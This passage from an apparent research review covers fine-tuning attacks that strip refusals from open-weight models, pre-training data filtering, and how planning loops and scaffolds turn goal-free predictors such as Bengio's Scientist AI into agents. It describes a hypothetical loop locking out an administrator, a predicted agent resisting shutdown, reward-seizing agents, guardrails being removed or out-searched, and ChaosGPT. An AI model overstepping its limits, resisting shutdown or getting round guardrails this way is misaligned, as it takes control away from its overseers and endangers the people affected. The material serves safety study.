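where L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. The symbol θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, R is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. In an anchoring defence, R is high if the simulated attack has made the model harmful. In a self-destruction defence, R is high if the attacked model still works well. Either way, the rehearsal has a fixed length, sometimes a single training step, and a real attacker can train for longer.

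Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights each. They trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, and repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on average and by at least 0.02. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after training, while the undefended model scored 0.528.

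Some defences did better on other models, usually at a cost in general ability. The table gives four results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

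VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, clearly held on Zephyr. But the defended Zephyr was much weaker from the start than the undefended version, which scored 0.664 for general ability. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and stopped after three passes, so they can't say whether VAA would have held for longer.

Hossain and colleagues also found that defences which helped could make models less capable. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by a method called TAR had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the unprotected model, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Two other defences cut Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models' average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still 0.70 or more.

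Tests by a safeguard's own inventors tend to overstate how long it lasts. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusal fails because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

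The full filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then assessed the content of the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged.

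O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can get 46% of the questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

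The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models were less resistant in one test that altered their internal signals, but only on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering them.

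A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.

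O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could read anything a search engine finds without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the person can't understand the search results. A filtered model's ability to use information it is given can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect the model to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

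The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training the model on false biology. This often raised its scores on the threat questions, perhaps because even false text familiarised it with the vocabulary.

The experiment used weak models that could only answer single questions, so the result may not carry over to a leading open model. There is some evidence that filtering works better at larger scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much medical ability with less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering multiplied the compute needed to learn a given amount about medicine by 7,000, and this factor grew with model size. But the figure applies to pre-training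 and doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing knowledge.

*DETER* (2026) tries to improve on filtering by also training the model not to predict medical text during pre-training. In a model with 113 million weights, this training made the knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, and combining it with filtering gave the same protection with less damage to general performance. Larger models might have enough capacity to retain the knowledge anyway if they still see it in their ordinary training text. The experiments stopped at about one billion weights and, like those of Rathi and Radford, covered only medicine.

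### Durability as a budget

A safeguard can be tamper-resistant against a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps. On one Qwen model, it reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the same defence left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

The developer has to choose the defence before release, and an attacker who has seen the weights can then choose how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues cite a remark from older research on attacking AI systems that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A useful claim about durability therefore includes how many steps and tokens of further training the safeguard withstood, what they cost, and how capable the model still was afterwards. *DETER* partly does this by counting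 the tokens of medical text needed for a protected model to match an unfiltered one on such text.

By this standard, even the result in *Deep Ignorance* is modest. The further training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. But O'Brien's team doesn't know how the effort spent on such data relates to an attack's success.

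In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. A million dollars would rent more than a thousand times as much computing as the *Deep Ignorance* test used. This attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training. To simulate the attack, OpenAI used its own best training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

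The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the others. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

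OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

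OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training. This had no clear effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything relevant, whereas halving a large body of biology text still leaves a lot to learn from.

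The study shows that gpt-oss's refusals could be removed completely and that the model without them was not very dangerous by OpenAI's standards. The second finding is weak evidence about later open models, some of which by mid-2026 matched much stronger closed models at hacking. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. They also admitted that an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss.

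OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little to the risk from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable study of a later open model. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models, described in heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*, are specialised tools for safety classification.

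### Could filtering remove agency?

If a model can remain ignorant of a branch of biology, a developer might also hope to keep it from learning to pursue goals. None of these studies tested whether this is possible, so any answer has to be inferred from what they did test.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies. They examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

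Agency seems closer to a general tendency than to a set of facts. Novels, news reports, emails and repair manuals all describe people choosing actions to get what they want. A filter that removed every such text would leave little to train on, and a word list like the one used for biology would be hard to write. Hacking is probably in between, because some of the knowledge is specialised but much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

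Filtering for agency would also lack the protection that scarce data may give in biology. Records of people and programs completing tasks are plentiful and mostly harmless, so someone could collect them openly to fine-tune a model into an agent. As in biology, the filtering could probably also be bypassed by supplying what the model lacks. A user can put a missing fact in the prompt, and outside software can similarly supply a goal and ask the model for the next step.

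A developer could still leave narrower material out of the training data, such as transcripts of AI agents at work, and skip the later training that teaches a model to use tools. This might keep a model from being a *good* agent. When gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests, it was mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early, and further training on hacking tasks did little to fix this. Reliable work on long tasks may therefore be expensive to add. But gpt-oss had already had extensive agent training, which may be why more training helped so little, and a model without any such training might improve quickly.

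## How a planning loop turns a goal-free predictor into an agent

Anyone who can query a goal-free predictor can build an agent around it by writing a *planning loop*, a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action that best serves a goal, takes that action and includes the result in the next query. The loop doesn't change the predictor's weights, so even a safeguard that withstood every kind of further training would not prevent this.

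### The decision rule

In decision theory, a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the beliefs can take the form of probabilities and the preferences the form of numbers called *utilities*. The agent picks the actions that give it the highest utility on average. A predictor already supplies the probabilities, so a programmer only has to add the utilities and a rule that combines the two:

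choose the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a, h) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The history h records what the loop has done and observed so far. P(o | a, h) is the predictor's probability that outcome o will follow if the loop takes action a after that history. U(o) is the utility the user has assigned to o.

Suppose a shop's website has gone down and the owner wants it back within an hour. She assigns a utility of 10 to the site being online by then and −2 to it still being offline. Her program can restart the server, restore yesterday's backup or delete old log files. The predictor estimates a 60% chance that a restart will work, so restarting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. The other two actions score lower, so the program restarts the server.

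The site stays down, and an error message shows that the disk is full. The program adds the failed restart and the message to the history, then runs the predictor on the same three actions again.

| Action | Chance of success, round 1 | Expected utility, round 1 | Chance of success, round 2 | Expected utility, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 60% | 5.2 | 5% | −1.4 |
| Restore yesterday's backup | 45% | 3.4 | 20% | 0.4 |
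| Delete old log files | 15% | −0.2 | 85% | 8.2 |

This time the program deletes the log files. The predictor's answers changed because the questions contained more information, not because anyone retrained it between rounds. Someone watching the server would see a system try one repair, take account of the failure and try a better one.

Suppose a rival wants the site to stay down and swaps the two utilities. With the first-round probabilities, deleting the log files scores 8.2, restoring the backup 4.6 and restarting the server 2.8. The rival's program deletes the log files because that is the least likely to bring the site back. The predictor gives both users the same answers, so the preference for one outcome over the other comes entirely from U.

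The rule works only if the probabilities describe what an action would cause. For example, if administrators restored backups only after everything else had failed, records would show that few sites recover soon after a restore, even if restoring works well. A useful predictor therefore has to estimate what would happen if the program intervened by taking a given action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the theory paper from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, uses such questions for a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an output or action whose predicted harm is too high. But "how likely is harm if the program does this?" has the same form as "how likely is success if the program does this?", so a developer would struggle to remove the ability to answer the second question while keeping the ability to answer the first.

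### What the user supplies

The shop owner added four things to the predictor: a goal, a list of actions, a way to carry them out and a memory.

Her goal, the pair of utilities, is incomplete. Restoring yesterday's backup would erase today's orders, but U doesn't include orders, so the calculation gives their loss no weight. The predictor could have forecast the loss accurately if the program had queried it about orders, but accurate forecasts don't correct a badly written goal.

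The action list limits what the loop can do. An inspector could check a list of three repairs in a minute. But a programmer could supply a single entry, "run any command", and let another model suggest the commands. The list would then cover almost everything a computer can do, and an inspector would learn very little from reading it.

Ordinary code with permission to log in to the server executes the commands. Without that code, the system could only suggest commands, and the owner would have to type them herself.

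Memory is the history that the program sends with every question, and a text file is enough to store it. Bengio and colleagues designed their predictor, Scientist AI, without memory between queries, so two identical queries get the same answer. They left memory out because an agent needs some lasting record of its goals and situation. But they note that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query.

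Once the loop has these four parts, instrumental goals can return. Suppose the owner wants the site to stay online for a month, and the action list includes changing account permissions. The predictor estimates a 93% chance of success if the program leaves the permissions alone, and 96% if it first locks out an administrator who sometimes takes the site down for maintenance. With the same utilities as before, these options score 9.16 and 9.52. The program therefore locks out the administrator, even though the owner didn't ask for that and the predictor has no preference.

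Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking their system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward. Picking plans that are likely to succeed may work much like maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to reach safely may push the search towards loopholes in the safety rules.

A user might also build a planning loop without meaning to. Scientist AI is meant to help researchers choose experiments by estimating how much each one would reduce uncertainty between competing theories. People carry out the chosen experiment and add the results to the data. If a laboratory replaces those people with a robot, it has built a planning loop with a goal (gaining information), a list of possible experiments, a machine to perform them and a growing record of results. Bengio and colleagues propose using a guardrail to check each experiment beforehand,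 but the laboratory would have to install it.

### AIXI, a formal precedent

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) formally defines such an agent, AIXI, which combines a universal predictor with a planner.

The predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It weights every computer program that could have produced the observations so far by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. The prediction is the weighted average of these programs' predictions.

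At step k, AIXI chooses its action by

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum is the predictor, which runs over every program q that would respond to a planned series of actions with a particular series of observations and rewards. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step m. The alternating maxima and sums on the left do the planning by choosing the best action at each of AIXI's turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses. Without the rewards and the maxima, only Solomonoff's predictor remains, which has no goal.

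No computer can run AIXI, because the sum includes infinitely many programs. But the construction also works with much weaker predictors. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that considered a restricted set of models and looked ahead by sampling possible futures. It learned from experience alone to play simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

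AIXI has a further problem because it receives its rewards as a signal from outside. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that a reward-maximising agent's best strategy is to seize control of its reward and preserve itself, if it can. A planning loop can avoid this if its utilities apply to the real state of the world. But the loop has the same weakness if the user writes "the status page shows green" when she means that customers can reach the shop, because falsifying the page would then score as well as repairing the site.

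### Asking what a capable agent would do

The second way to turn a predictor into an agent needs no utilities. The user describes a capable agent that shares her goal and asks the predictor what that agent would do next.

For the broken website, the program might give the predictor a prompt describing an experienced engineer who is at the keyboard and wants the site back within an hour. It adds the history and uses the predictor to estimate how likely she is to type each of several commands. Then it runs the most likely command, records the result and repeats the process for her next one. The forecast of what a good engineer would choose already includes a judgement about whether a command will work, so the predictor never estimates that separately.

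A language model that has only learned to continue human text can serve the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a scaffold can put a goal in the model's input at every turn. The output is then a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written.

An honest predictor can still cause harm when a program acts on its answers. LawZero's design marks most training text as something a person said, so that the predictor treats expressions of human goals as evidence and doesn't adopt the goals. The predictor should then forecast planning and deception accurately without engaging in either. But if a user asks what a skilled fraudster would write to a victim and a program sends the answer, the victim receives a fraudulent message even though the prediction was honest.

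The two methods tend to fail differently. A loop that maximises utility can pick an action that no sensible person would take, because it scores well. A loop that imitates a capable agent is more likely to do something familiar, but it also copies that agent's habits. People often resist being dismissed, so a predicted person might also resist being switched off. If a user asked about an agent far more capable than any human, the predictor would have to extrapolate, because its training data contains no example of one.

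### How many questions a plan takes

A loop that looks only one step ahead needs few predictions, but many goals require a series of actions. With 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps, there are 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences. If each action can also lead to either of two observations, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible paths, and each extra step multiplies that number by 20.

Like a person, a program can plan without listing every possible action. It can use the second method to get a few plausible suggestions and the decision rule to choose among them. The times in the table assume one query per second and exclude the calls that generate the suggestions.

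| Method | Queries for 5 steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Score every sequence of 10 actions | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Score every path, with two possible observations after each action | 3,200,000 | 37 days |
| Score 20 complete plans that a model has suggested | 20 | 20 seconds |
| Score 3 suggested actions at each step and take the best | 15 | 15 seconds |

For ten steps, the exhaustive search needs 10 billion queries and the last method needs 30. The number of queries is therefore a weak barrier to anyone with a reasonable source of suggestions. The shorter search may miss the best plan, particularly if that plan is unusual or starts with a step that looks bad on its own, but a decent plan is enough for most users.

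Exhaustive search also tends to pick plans that the predictor has overrated, because predictors make mistakes and the search chooses the highest score. More computing power doesn't fix this. If the predictor badly overrates one sequence in 10,000, at random, a search through 100,000 sequences will include about ten of these errors, and one of them may well get the top score. A set of 20 suggestions has only about a 0.2% chance of containing one.

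The same effect threatens a guardrail. If a planner tries enough actions, it may find a harmful one that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio compared this to a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safety training. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can refuse to act on unreliable ones. This helps as long as those estimates are sound in the unusual cases that a search turns up.

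### How Bengio's position changed

In a February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat both ways of turning Scientist AI into an agent mainly as misuse. To protect against it, they propose a guardrail built from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. They stress that technical measures alone can't remove these risks.

The emphasis began to shift later that year, when Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called the predictor a building block for safe agents, though he gave few details. He said researchers would have to design those agents not to exploit errors in the guardrail.

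By April 2026 Bengio was presenting the planning loop as part of his proposal. The host of 80,000 Hours raised an old criticism, that someone could ask the predictor how likely each action was to achieve a goal and then choose the action most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed that his agent would work much like this. He also said that in earlier talks he had overemphasized the system's lack of agency, given that "what the world is demanding" is agents.

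In his version, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the website example, restoring the backup had a 45% chance of success in the first round. If the safety goal is to lose no orders, the chance of meeting both goals is close to zero, and the program would not consider restoring the backup. This improves on the owner's two utilities, but only because someone thought of the orders in advance.

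Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor, but the theory paper that followed in July 2026 doesn't contain that result. Its guarantee covers the predictor behind a guardrail and excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial queries and situations in which several predictors interact. The paper leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

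### Agency in code that people can inspect

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* places any agency the system needs in the scaffold. Whenever the scaffold chooses between outputs, it has to follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

The guardrail compares the probability p of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. If an answer would raise the chance of a serious data leak from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks the answer and one with α = 1 lets it through. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should choose the threshold, since it reflects how much risk people will accept.

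Checking answers one at a time can miss small risks that add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the increases simply add, a harm that began with a chance of 1 in 10,000 ends with a chance of about 1.5%, even though each answer would pass a check that allows increases of up to 0.5. The theory paper suggests a total risk budget for the whole period of use, but says that applying one to a real system would first require establishing how the separate risks combine.

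Blocking is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is usually true for a system that answers questions, but not for a planning loop that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new server. For agents, the paper therefore calls for a cautious default action, which someone has to design for each setting.

A larger limitation is that the guardrail is part of the scaffold, so the owner of the weights can write another scaffold without it or raise α until the guardrail blocks nothing. In Wiblin's published highlights of their interview, Bengio says that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". He adds that such a person could also tell the AI to fend for itself, which would be as dangerous as an accidental loss of control.

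A developer that keeps the predictor on its own servers can at least run the guardrail there, but many of a planning loop's queries would look harmless individually. For example, a query about whether a restart will fix a server is normal, and the action happens later on the user's machine. The developer would have to recognise the pattern across many queries, which a user could spread over several accounts.

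### The debate over tools and oracles

People disagreed about how far a question-answering system is from an agent long before Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a safer alternative to agents. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for concentrating on agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then takes the action, while a tool displays it and explains the reasons. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

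Karnofsky's tool is closer to an agent than Bengio's predictor is, because it already has a goal and searches over actions. It lacks only the code to carry out the actions it recommends. This makes his distinction between tools and agents easy to erase. If a person always follows the tool's advice, a programmer can replace her with a few lines of code that do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that a user can check a driving route but may be unable to check a complicated plan, such as one for curing a disease. The plan might have side effects that the user wouldn't know to ask about. Leaving a person in charge of carrying out the plan protects her only if she understands what she is approving.

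In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that owners of tool AIs will face economic pressure to turn them into agents, even if the tools are safer. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act, so a competitor with an agent will be faster and cheaper. He also argued that agents become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on.

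The first half of this argument has held up well. Leading AI companies now build and sell agents, and Bengio has changed how he presents his design partly in response to demand for them. The second half is less certain. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a predictor can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without doing any trial and error itself. He also expects better reasoning to make his system more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data. LawZero had not yet run the comparisons that would test this.

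More recent critics say that the line between an oracle and an agent is thin for technical reasons too. A program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier if a person reads the ratings. If another program plays the highest-rated move, the two together are a chess player, even though the rating program hasn't changed. Agency might also appear whenever people systematically follow a system's answers, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it.

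The measure of agency Bengio proposed in his 2025 talk gives a similar result. He calls a system agentic if it reliably reaches its goals despite chance and opposition, and he measures this by how unlikely random actions would be to do as well. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough, and a game takes about a hundred such moves. Random play would therefore win with a probability of about 0.01^100, or 10^(−200), which corresponds to about 660 bits of agency. A predictor that only estimates each move's chance of winning does not win games, but adding a rule that plays the best-rated move could give the combined system the full 660 bits.

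Defenders of the predictor reply that this overlooks what makes agents dangerous, which is that they choose outputs for their effects. If its operators decide to ignore every request for wider access, an agent seeking it will try a different argument. An honest predictor gives its best estimate of the probability, whatever the operators intend to do with it. Defenders add that a system will almost certainly become an agent if developers reward it for a company's share price over several years, but is much less likely to if they score it only on the accuracy of its answers. Someone may still choose to add a planning loop to a system trained for accuracy.

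This reply is convincing for the predictor alone, but the planning loop restores the property that the defenders worry about. If the history shows that the operators ignore requests for access, the predictor will give further requests a low chance of success, and the decision rule will select some other action. That behaviour then comes from a short piece of code that an inspector can read, which is much better than having it hidden in billions of weights. But the code is auditable only if its owner allows an inspection, and someone who builds a loop for a harmful purpose won't allow one.

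### Hidden goals and added goals

Much of the disagreement comes from treating hidden goals and added goals as one problem. A *hidden goal* is a preference that a model acquires in training without its developers choosing it, while a user writes an *added goal* into the prompt or the scaffold. Goal removal is a method for preventing hidden goals, and the evidence for it covers only those.

The central theorem in LawZero's paper makes this clear. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm despite the guardrail:

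probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error. C is the greatest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system, but the paper argues that both should be small.

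The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring together would be 10^(−20,000). Real mistakes aren't independent, and the theorem doesn't assume they are, but the example shows why such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident.

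The argument for a small C rests on consequence-invariance, under which nothing in training rewards the pattern. The paper gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published prediction. A predictor that fully meets this condition can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. The condition still allows steering towards zero, which looks the same from both directions. It also holds exactly only for an ideal predictor, and real ones will fall short of it during training.

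An added goal undermines both arguments. The coordination no longer has to arise by chance, because the planning loop keeps the same goal from one query to the next. The loop also doesn't need the predictor to make 10,000 mistakes. Accurate answers are enough if there is no guardrail, and if there is one, the loop can search for the few actions whose danger it underestimates. Even if the theorem is correct, a user could still build a dangerous agent from a predictor that satisfies it.

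Removing a predictor's goals is still valuable. Today's language models may have both problems, with goals of their own that interfere with their users' goals. A predictor without hidden goals wouldn't deceive its auditors, who could trust its forecasts when checking another system's actions. If it became part of a harmful agent, investigators could look for the cause in the goal, the action list and the guardrail settings, and deleting the planning loop would stop the system from acting as an agent.

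Whether anyone adds a harmful goal depends on who can query the predictor and what they can connect it to, which are matters for affordance restrictions and law. Bengio draws the same conclusion in Wiblin's highlights. Because he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control, he considers it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

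## What scaffolds and agent fine-tuning add, and what they cost

A programmer can build an agent around a language model in days, often with free software. How well the agent works depends mostly on the model, although an unsuitable scaffold can waste much of the model's ability. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can also make a model a better agent, mainly on tasks like those in the examples. But most experiments used models already trained to some extent to follow instructions or use tools, so they give only indirect evidence about turning a goal-free predictor into an agent.

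### Auto-GPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published Auto-GPT, a free program that let the model work towards a goal the user had typed in ordinary English, without further instructions. The program prompted the model for its reasoning, a plan, criticism of the plan and a command. It carried out the command, such as a web search, saved the result and prompted the model again. Users needed a paid OpenAI account but not the model's weights.

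Within two weeks someone had used the program to make ChaosGPT by giving it goals that included destroying humanity, which took no more skill than giving it harmless ones. ChaosGPT reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about people.

Auto-GPT worked poorly. It often repeated the same subtask because it lost track of what it had already done, and it built on its own mistakes. At OpenAI's lowest GPT-4 prices, a step with 7,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost $0.27, so 50 steps cost $13.50 whether or not they made progress.

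*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested the same loop with four models in two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent had to buy a product matching a description from a shop with about 1.2 million items. In ALFWorld, it had to do household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The last row of the table gives the results, without Auto-GPT, of small models that other researchers had trained for each environment.

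| Model | Success in WebShop | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Small specialised models | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Vicuna, an open-weight model, failed in WebShop because it couldn't write its answers in the format the program required. GPT-4's lead over the specialised model in WebShop means little because the test had only 50 tasks, but its lead in ALFWorld is clear. Little of this came from adapting the program. Yang and colleagues described each tool to the model and added one to three examples of its use, which helped a lot.

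Long tasks magnify differences between models. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Real agents can repair some mistakes, so they succeed more often than this calculation implies, but it helps explain why a loop that is useless with one model can be useful with a somewhat better one.

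### How much the scaffold matters

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depending on its harness. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These scores came from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the gap was almost as large, 62.7% against 98.6%.

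The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. With reasoning switched off, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so preserving the hidden reasoning can't fully explain the gain.

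OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

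OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found similar savings in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. In games the model solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Much of the improvement came from keeping work the model had already done. A better model also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, about 55 points below GPT-6 Astra's score with the Standard harness.

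OpenAI controls its models' hidden reasoning and could stop preserving it for a customer it distrusts, but someone running an open-weight model can save all of that model's reasoning in a text file.

Other comparisons keep the model fixed and change the harness, with very mixed results. The table combines figures from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026); *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of coding agents; and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which collects results from several leaderboards. GAIA is a test of assistant tasks such as finding information online and reading files.

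| Model | Type of task | Gap between best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Coding | Nearly 48 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 34 points |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Coding | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harder assistant tasks | 28 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Coding | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | Coding | 15.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Harder assistant tasks | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | Coding | 4.4 points |

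The survey's figures suggest that better models depend less on their harness, since the gap shrinks from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.4 points for the later Opus models. But the figures come from separate reports, and the Opus row combines two versions of the model.

Starace tested the idea more directly, after publicly registering a prediction that the gap would be smaller for more capable models. He ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop that alternates reasoning and action, a planner followed by an executor, and a group of planner, actor and rater roles. Contrary to his prediction, Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

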